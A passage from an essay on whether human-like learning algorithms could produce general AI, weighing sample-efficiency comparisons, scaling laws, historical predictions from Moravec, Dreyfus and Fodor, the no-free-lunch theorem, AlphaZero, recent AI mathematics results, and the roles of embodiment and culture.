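His critics think that most of the apparent gap comes from priors, size and unequal comparisons. They argue that the 30 hours are only the last stage of nearly two decades of training, while a network that starts with random weights has to learn everything at once. They also point out that a car's network has to run on the car's own computer, which limits its size. Tesla's fourth-generation computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at half a byte each. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. If larger networks need less data, a small network has to train on more miles of driving to compensate.

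Limited memory in the car's computer is a good explanation for why companies can't sell such a car, but a weaker one for why nobody has built one as an experiment. A laboratory could run a huge network in a data centre and have it drive in a simulator, where the size of the car's computer wouldn't matter. The experiment would still be expensive, and a company that already has a working robotaxi has little reason to pay for it. That nobody has built such a system is therefore some evidence for Byrnes, but it doesn't prove that nobody could build one with known methods.

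The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. One critic gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. That is far more than 30 hours, and the critic agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether those ideas will resemble current methods.

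GPT-6 Astra, a general model with broad earlier training, learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. Byrnes says machines can't yet do this kind of learning with driving. But Astra had unlimited time to think between moves. A driver has limited time and must also control a heavy vehicle whose brakes and tyres behave differently from day to day.

### Removing what players already know

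A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much of people's speed can come from prior knowledge. They built a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and fetches a key to open a door. Then they made versions that removed familiar cues. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of objects. In others, distracting blocks covered the screen, textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on, things that worked the same way looked different, or the game was turned on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

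Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. Hiding the main cues about objects all at once raised the time people needed from under 2 minutes to over 20. The players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising what worked.

A test of a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller version of the game partly ruled out the objection that the altered game was simply harder to see. Hiding what objects were, or where one could stand, made little difference to the program, because it had never relied on such knowledge. But it learned more slowly when similar things stopped looking similar.

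People took more than ten times as long on a game when it stopped matching what they knew. This undermines the *ARC-AGI-3* report's claim that machine reasoning depends on knowledge of a subject while human reasoning does not. ARC-AGI-3 also relies on human core knowledge, which gives people a prior that suits the test and makes Astra's success more impressive.

In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues wrote a program with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned many Atari-style games about as quickly as people by building and testing explicit theories of each game, without a deep network. This is evidence that prior knowledge matters, but it does not show that deep learning can acquire the same knowledge.

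Neither study can separate the priors people inherit from those they learn as children, and neither measures how good the human learning algorithm is. Even the 20-minute game didn't test learning without prior knowledge, because players without their usual cues still knew that objects persist and that pressing keys has an effect.

### Two hours of Atari

Machines can also learn quickly in a narrow setting without much earlier experience. In a standard test, a program gets 100,000 decisions in each Atari game. At four frames per decision and 60 frames a second, that is just under two hours of play. The human testers who set the usual comparison scores also had about two hours of practice.

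In 2024 Shengjie Wang and colleagues reported that EfficientZero V2 beat the human scores on this test. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human tester, its median score was 1.29 and its mean 2.43. The median is more informative because a few extremely high scores can pull up the mean. The program still struggled with some games with rare rewards that require long exploration. Knowing in advance that a key probably opens a door helps in such games.

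EfficientZero V2 learns a model of the game that predicts the result of each action. Before acting, it uses the model to simulate several possible futures, and it repeatedly revisits old experience to learn more from it. It learns so much from two hours of play by doing a great deal of additional computation.

Byrnes doubts that this makes it as efficient a learner as a person. He gives the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess after some 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. People mostly stop attending to the world while they replay a memory or imagine a game, so imagined experience replaces real experience instead of adding to it. At one minute per game, 40 million games would take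 76 years without a break.

One possible reply is that the brain rehearses unconsciously and much faster than real time. Replay in resting rats is some evidence for this, since it is roughly 20 times as fast as the original run through the maze. Byrnes finds it implausible that such rehearsal makes up the difference, and a factor of 20 wouldn't come close to explaining 40 million games.

The right way to count a machine's experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. A robotics company with plenty of computers but few hours of recordings should count only real experience, and by that standard EfficientZero V2 matches people on many games. Anyone asking whether the brain has a better algorithm should count the imagined experience too.

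### Counting words, pictures and synapses

The gap in training data between machines and people is largest for language. A 12-year-old has encountered perhaps 100 million words, while leading language models train on tens of trillions, hundreds of thousands of times as many.

Much of that text teaches things that children never learn, such as tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, so the ratio doesn't compare the words needed to learn the same skill. A yearly contest called BabyLM comes closer to a fair comparison by limiting entrants to 100 million words or fewer. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who ran it, reported that on tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning models of 2023 beat some models trained on trillions of words. Ordinary networks can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child meets, though they don't gain a 12-year-old's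 understanding of the world.

Companies have also had little reason to economise on text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a model on the same text up to four times is nearly as useful as training it on the same total amount of new text. In 2025 Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents on the same themes as existing ones. Adding these to the training data gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. Such methods need more computation, which helps explain why companies preferred to collect more text while it was cheap.

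Size accounts for another part of the gap. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how a language model's loss depends on its number of weights, N, and the number of words and pieces of words it reads, D. With later corrections by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula is approximately

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

For a network with 32 billion weights trained on 36 trillion pieces of text, limited size adds 0.106 to the loss and limited data adds 0.023, a total of 0.129. For a network with 150 trillion weights, as many as the brain has synapses, limited size adds only 0.006. Limited data can then add 0.123 for the same total loss, so the larger network needs only about 350 billion pieces of text, about a hundredth as much.

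That is a large reduction, but models would still need thousands of times as many words as people. The calculation is also only a rough guide, because it extrapolates almost ten-thousandfold from the networks behind the formula, which had at most about 16 billion weights, and because a synapse is not equivalent to a weight.

Critics of the word comparison add that children hear words while seeing, touching and moving. This experience may amount to as much data as a language model's training text, or more, when measured in the units that models use for pictures and sound. When somebody points at a zebra and names it, a child already knows what a horse looks like, whereas a model trained only on text has to infer the meaning of "zebra" from other words.

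Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain is visual, yet people born blind are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. He makes the same point about deafblind people, who miss more than 99.5% of the usual data. The amount of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people learn so well. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what children see as training data should also count the enormous number of pictures that current models train on.

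This is convincing against an argument that simply adds up bits, but it doesn't show that experience beyond words is unimportant. What people see changes little from one moment to the next, so losing sight removes a much smaller share of useful information than of raw data. Blind and deafblind people also explore by touch, and they learn from others who describe what they can't perceive. A few hours of handling objects and seeing what happens may teach more than years of looking at them, but neither side can check this because neither has a way to measure useful information.

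### An experiment that could settle more

Comparisons between people and machines can show, for example, how many moves GPT-6 Astra needs to learn a game or whether a network can learn grammar from 100 million words. Such results can refute a claim that machines can never learn a certain task as quickly as people. They can't show why one learner is faster, because people and machines differ in their priors, size, bodies, goals and imagined practice as well as in their learning algorithms.

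For driving, a better test would compare machines with each other. Researchers could give several networks the same long and varied experience without any driving in it, followed by 30 hours in a realistic simulator. They could vary the size of the network and the learning algorithm separately. If a very large network of an existing kind drove well, Byrnes would be wrong that driving takes a new algorithm. If existing kinds of network kept failing at every size, his case would be much stronger, though someone could still blame the choice of experience. If a new algorithm succeeded where the old ones had failed, researchers would still have to check whether it came from the brain.

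## From separate skills to general ability: does the inference hold?

Even if machines can see, transcribe speech and drive, it doesn't follow that they will soon learn almost anything. Nobody can test that inference directly, so its supporters extrapolate from these skills. Extrapolation works well when the remaining tasks resemble the finished ones, and most of the dispute is about whether general thought resembles seeing and hearing.

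### From the retina to the whole brain

The best-known extrapolation is numerical. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robots already had programs that did similar work. Each of its million output fibres reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

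100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the estimate to 100 trillion calculations a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would be this powerful in the 2020s. He was right, since Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, which lists for $1,999, does about 100 trillion simple calculations a second.

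The card doesn't think like a person, and the reasons lie in the estimate's assumptions. One is that the whole brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. With the 1998 chapter's figures (100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), that method gives 1 trillion. By that estimate, the best supercomputers of 1998, which managed a few trillion, had already overtaken the brain.

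The more serious assumption is that efficient programs can replace groups of neurons. The estimate allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate one. Someone therefore has to work out what each group of about a thousand neurons does and write an efficient program to do the same. Engineers could do this for the retina because its function was clear, but Moravec chose the retina for that reason, so it is a poor guide to how hard the rest of the brain will be.

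He also had an argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he said the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious. He wanted robots to develop in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. If reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top of ancient skills of perception and movement, then a machine that has mastered those skills already has most of what general intelligence requires.

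Moravec's argument is good, but machines have since developed in a different order, passing professional exams before they could do housework. Zador and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no system could crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. So machines can reason well without first mastering the older skills, and progress on those skills is weaker evidence about reasoning than Moravec supposed.

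A more recent version of the inference depends entirely on one undiscovered algorithm. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence rests on a single learning algorithm that differs from deep learning and that people will eventually understand. He discusses an estimate that simulating a brain for 30 years would take 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ operations in all, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. If so, Byrnes thinks there is at least a one in four chance that industry could be using the algorithm at full scale within ten years of its discovery.

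The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the estimate for the brain. If the brain estimate is roughly right, computing power stopped being the main obstacle some time ago. But the comparison doesn't show how to find the algorithm, or whether there is only one.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined the field's progress for the RAND Corporation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He reported that the chess program by Simon and two colleagues had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old beginner. He wrote that researchers who took early successes as progress towards general intelligence were like a man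 who climbs a tree to reach the moon.

He later called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Dreyfus also gave a reason to think AI was climbing a tree. He believed people rely on abilities a digital computer can't have, such as keeping a whole situation vaguely in mind, separating the essential from the incidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He therefore denied that intelligent activities lie on one continuum and sorted them into four areas.

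| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Word-by-word translation | Possible | Already done in 1965 |
| Simple formal systems | Draughts, nim, elementary logic | Possible | Done |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Possible only to a small extent | Machines beat the chess champion in 1997 and a top Go player in 2016, and proved major theorems in 2026 |
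| Everyday activity without strict rules | Natural language, riddles, distorted patterns | Impossible | Language models translate, solve riddles and read messy handwriting |

The last two rows count against Dreyfus, whose critics had been scornful from the start. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) singled out Dreyfus's claim that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people.

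But the programs Dreyfus criticised did not develop into the ones that succeeded. Simon's group wrote explicit rules of thumb for searching through possibilities, whereas modern systems learn mostly from data. Dreyfus had observed that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they gave up alchemy and studied the nucleus. He was right that early success doesn't guarantee reaching the goal, just as climbing a tree brings someone closer to the moon but can't get them there. But he couldn't tell which of today's methods will fall short in the same way, and no one else can tell from the analogy either.

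### Are the finished skills the easy kind?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a different reason for doubting the continuum. He thought the mind's input systems, which handle perception and language, are *modular*, meaning above all that each one works only with its own inputs and store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system doesn't use what the person knows.

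The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains why Fodor concluded that general thought isn't modular. Forming a belief can draw on anything a person knows, so even botany could constrain astronomy. It also requires checking that the belief fits the person's other beliefs, by judging how simple and plausible the whole system is. A module can't do either, because it has no access to the rest of the system.

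This matters for the argument from finished skills because seeing and recognising speech are both input systems. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) suspected that science has serious hope of understanding only modular systems, such as these. If he was right, engineers who copied the brain would succeed with one input system after another and then get stuck, and they could not predict this from their early successes.

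Critics have challenged both parts of this view. Vision and hearing interact more than strict modularity allows. For example, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to the account of general thought in *On Fodor's Problem*, arguing that Fodor modelled individual thinking on science, a public enterprise in which people have libraries and years to work. One person deciding something in a few seconds needn't consult everything they know. A system can also have access to all its information without searching through all of it.

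Language models are now a practical counterexample to part of Fodor's pessimism. In a transformer, any word in the input can influence how any other is processed, and the same weights store what the model has learned about botany and astronomy. These models still produce false statements, so they are imperfect at forming beliefs. But Fodor's argument was about what scientists can explain, and engineers can sometimes build systems that nobody can explain. The designers of language models did not have to understand general thought before building something that does a good deal of it.

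### Mitchell's objection and the moving goal

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the account of the first-step fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), noting that people had called Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 steps towards general intelligence. She denied that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle was common sense, which includes basic knowledge of space, time and causes and the ability to apply it in new situations. Machines often got the right answers through shortcuts, such as chance regularities in the training data, and failed when the situation changed.

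She also warned against what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics. In 1976 McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", and suggested using names like "G0034" until someone had shown that a more descriptive one was justified. His advice also applies to "learning to learn". A network that has learned to count coin tosses does learn to learn in the technical sense, but fewer people would assume that this ability was the last thing missing from a mind if it had a neutral name.

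In an online discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step, given that it could pick up a task from a few examples. Mitchell had stressed that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier for machines than tasks people find easy. Ngo replied that, by the same reasoning, if chess and Go were easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another participant objected that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics is open-ended. Events in 2026 have shown that Ngo was right, at least about mathematics.

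Defenders of AI complain that all these critics move the goal whenever a machine reaches it. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If playing chess and translating each counted as thinking only until a machine did it, then no machine's achievement could ever count.

The complaint that critics change the test is fair against only some of them. Someone who expected only a general intelligence to win at chess, and then watched a machine win that could do nothing else, has learned that chess was a poor measure of general intelligence and is right to change the test. But this becomes an evasion if the critic won't say in advance what would count as evidence of general intelligence.

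In the early 1960s, Paul Armer asked for a clearly defined task that only people could do but that machines might one day manage. Dreyfus offered everyday activities without strict rules, such as using natural language. Machines can now do much of this. Sceptics who give no dates or thresholds are harder to refute, as one participant in the discussion of Mitchell's paper complained, but that doesn't make them right.

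### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Some people think the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general learning. David Wolpert proved these theorems for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997.

Suppose there are eight kinds of mushroom, and a rule makes each one edible or poisonous. A learner has seen six of them and must predict the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, and they differ in how they treat the remaining two: both edible, both poisonous, or one of each in either order. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four rules, it gets one of the two right, the same as tossing a coin.

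The theorem generalises this. Every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when results are averaged over all possible rules, with each rule counting equally. On that average, neither a brain nor a network with a trillion weights does better than random guessing. A learner that does better than chance under some rules must do worse than chance under others.

The words "each counting equally" are important because nearly all possible rules are little better than lists of random answers. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of object and 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Fewer than 2^1,001 of these rules can be described in 1,000 bits or less, which is a fraction smaller than 1 in 2^1,047,575.

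But the real world has regularities. Similar mushrooms tend to have similar effects, and the laws of physics don't change overnight. A learner whose assumptions suit these regularities can do well at a very wide range of real problems, and it does poorly only in worlds unlike ours. So the theorem rules out a learner that succeeds everywhere without assumptions, but not one as general as a person.

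George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, draw much the same conclusion. More assumptions make learning faster but limit the problems a learner can solve, so engineers need a set that balances speed and generality. The brain proves that such a set exists, and they propose looking for it there. The brain is a sensible place to look, but the theorem doesn't imply that it is the only one. Vision transformers, for example, learned from data a useful assumption that their designers had left out.

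The same paper raises an evolutionary objection to inferring general ability from separate skills. George and colleagues compare a network trained for one job to an animal adapted to one niche. Frogs are good at catching flies and geckos at climbing walls, but nobody thinks that combining enough of the circuits behind such skills would produce a general intelligence. The researchers credit mammals' flexibility mostly to a new structure, the neocortex, which builds models of the world that an animal can use for many purposes.

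### Chess, then board games in general

Chess is the best historical test of the inference because people made their predictions before a machine succeeded. In 1958 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might refuse to play because it would rather talk about poetry.

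IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips and evaluated them using some 8,000 features that engineers and grandmasters had helped to choose. Searching ahead is a general idea, but the chips and features were useless for anything except chess. Go programs at the time still played like amateurs.

Moravec took Deep Blue's match with Kasparov as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at about a thirtieth of that power, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to a game as strange as chess. But the share Kasparov could apply is a guess, and changing it would have supported a different estimate.

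AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a much better case for the optimists. It started with the rules of a game and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. The same method produced programs that beat the strongest ones at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess it could win while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for its main rival, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. A successor, MuZero, learned these games without being given the rules, and also learned Atari games.

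DeepMind used the same method to train AlphaZero on each game, but it trained a new network each time, and the one that had mastered chess couldn't play Go at all. AlphaZero is progress toward a general way of making skilled machines, within the class of problems that have clear goals and allow unlimited practice. It doesn't show that one machine can use an old skill to acquire a new one.

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, comes closer to testing whether many separate skills produce general ability. One network with 1.2 billion weights learned 604 control tasks, including games and moving a robot arm, mostly by imitating programs that specialised in each. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half the specialist program's score. This training helped it learn some new tasks but not an unfamiliar Atari game, so combining many skills in one network did not give it a general ability to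 learn more.

### Breadth from predicting text

Machines became broadly capable in another way, by learning a single task: predicting the next word in a text. Because people write about nearly everything, a model that keeps improving at this task has to learn a bit of almost every subject. Predicting the word after "the capital of Kenya is" takes geography, and predicting what follows "17 times 6 equals" takes arithmetic.

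Engineers then train the model with rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that it had rewarded for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions at this stage and added no module for mathematics.

Two results from November 2026 show how far such training has gone. The first concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but a clever method still finds the determinant of an n by n table in about n³ steps. Nobody had found a comparable method for the permanent, and since the late 1970s nobody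 had been able to show that none exists. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the permanent can't be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, a result known as VP ≠ VNP. Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The other is about multiplying two n by n tables. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced this to about n^2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI-generated proof establishes that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Many experts had expected 2, so the model can't simply have repeated what mathematicians already believed.

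These proofs matter to a current dispute about test scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It adds that recent audits of benchmarks seriously undermine the evidence of progress. Bad benchmarks are a good reason to distrust a score, since the training data may have included the answers. That objection doesn't apply to these proofs, because nobody had solved the problems before.

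Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a program can check proofs and give rewards millions of times without human help. Physical tasks such as cooking an omelette are much harder to check automatically. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of skill across a very demanding field, but weaker evidence about physical skills or learning from little data.

The original inference held up only in part. People who expected general ability to follow the narrow successes of the 2010s were closer to the truth than those who expected progress to stall. But engineers made that progress by training one kind of network on a task so broad that it covered many skills at once, not by adding up vision, speech and driving or copying one brain function after another. Zador and colleagues see a weakness in this approach, because human reasoning and language depend on separate brain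 systems and language evolved late. That would be worrying if machines had to be organised like brains, but whether they do is disputed.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, argued in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but in the long run general methods that can use more computing power work better. He thought search and learning were the two methods that scale in this way. His examples were chess, Go, vision and speech. In speech, Jelinek's group had found word counts more useful than grammar.

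Sutton's lesson is a reason not to copy what the visual cortex has learned to detect, since a larger network could learn this for itself. The lesson applies much less to copying the brain's *learning procedure*, which might be the kind of general method Sutton recommends.

The usual objection is that someone has to invent the general methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, pointing out that people, not larger computers, designed convolutional networks with built-in assumptions about images. Zador and colleagues go further, writing that the major designs all originated in academic research, mostly with help from neuroscience, and that industry only scaled them up.

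The transformer is an awkward case for this objection, because it came from Google's work on translation. Still, the weaker version is sound. More computing power helps only once somebody has a method that can use it, and artificial neurons, which nearly all of today's methods use, began as a simplified model of real ones. Sutton's examples show that computing power decided which ideas succeeded, but not where the next idea will come from.

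It is also unclear whether language models support the lesson. They use enormous computing power, but they learn from text that people wrote. In 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that systems that learn from their own experience might overtake language models, which would make language models another example of relying too much on human knowledge.

### What "alone" leaves out

The claim that the brain's algorithms alone will produce general learning leaves out the body and senses those algorithms work with. Mitchell calls it a fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that even abstract concepts draw on the brain's systems for sensing and moving, and that emotions are part of thinking. Zador and colleagues give the example of the word "heavy". A child has spent months picking things up before learning the word, whereas a language model learns it from the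 words that appear around it. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and few robots have anything close to that density.

Ngo found this idea vague. Some networks already combine pictures with words, and programs that play games already perceive and act. Even if the body is crucial to human emotions, it is a big leap to say that a machine without one can't have them. Byrnes also expects a machine to need only a little practice in the real world, because people who have spent their lives there quickly learn to get around in a virtual one.

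In 2002 Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported that toddlers with a severe inherited muscle disease, who could hardly move and had never walked, were if anything ahead of schedule in learning language. So a child doesn't need to walk to learn to talk, though these children could still see, touch and be held. The proofs of 2026 suggest that a machine can do abstract reasoning without a body. But general learning, as the argument defines it, includes a wide range of new skills, and some of them, such as making an omelette, can't be learned without a way to handle objects.

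Culture probably matters more. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to children aged two and a half, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from others. Much of adults' ability may come from learning what other people have already worked out.

Even an ability as basic as exact counting seems to need a cultural invention, a list of counting words, as well as a brain. The clearest evidence comes from deaf adults in Nicaragua who never learned a conventional language and communicate with gestures of their own. They hold jobs, handle money and live among people who count, but in 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably match the exact number of objects in a set larger than three. They had normal human brains, with whatever algorithms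 those contain, but nobody had taught them counting words.

Language models get a large share of human culture from their training text, so their success isn't due to an algorithm alone either. Learned skills are also easier to copy between machines than to pass between people. Moravec noted in 1998 that each animal has to learn for itself, while a company can train a speech recogniser once and sell every customer a fully trained copy.
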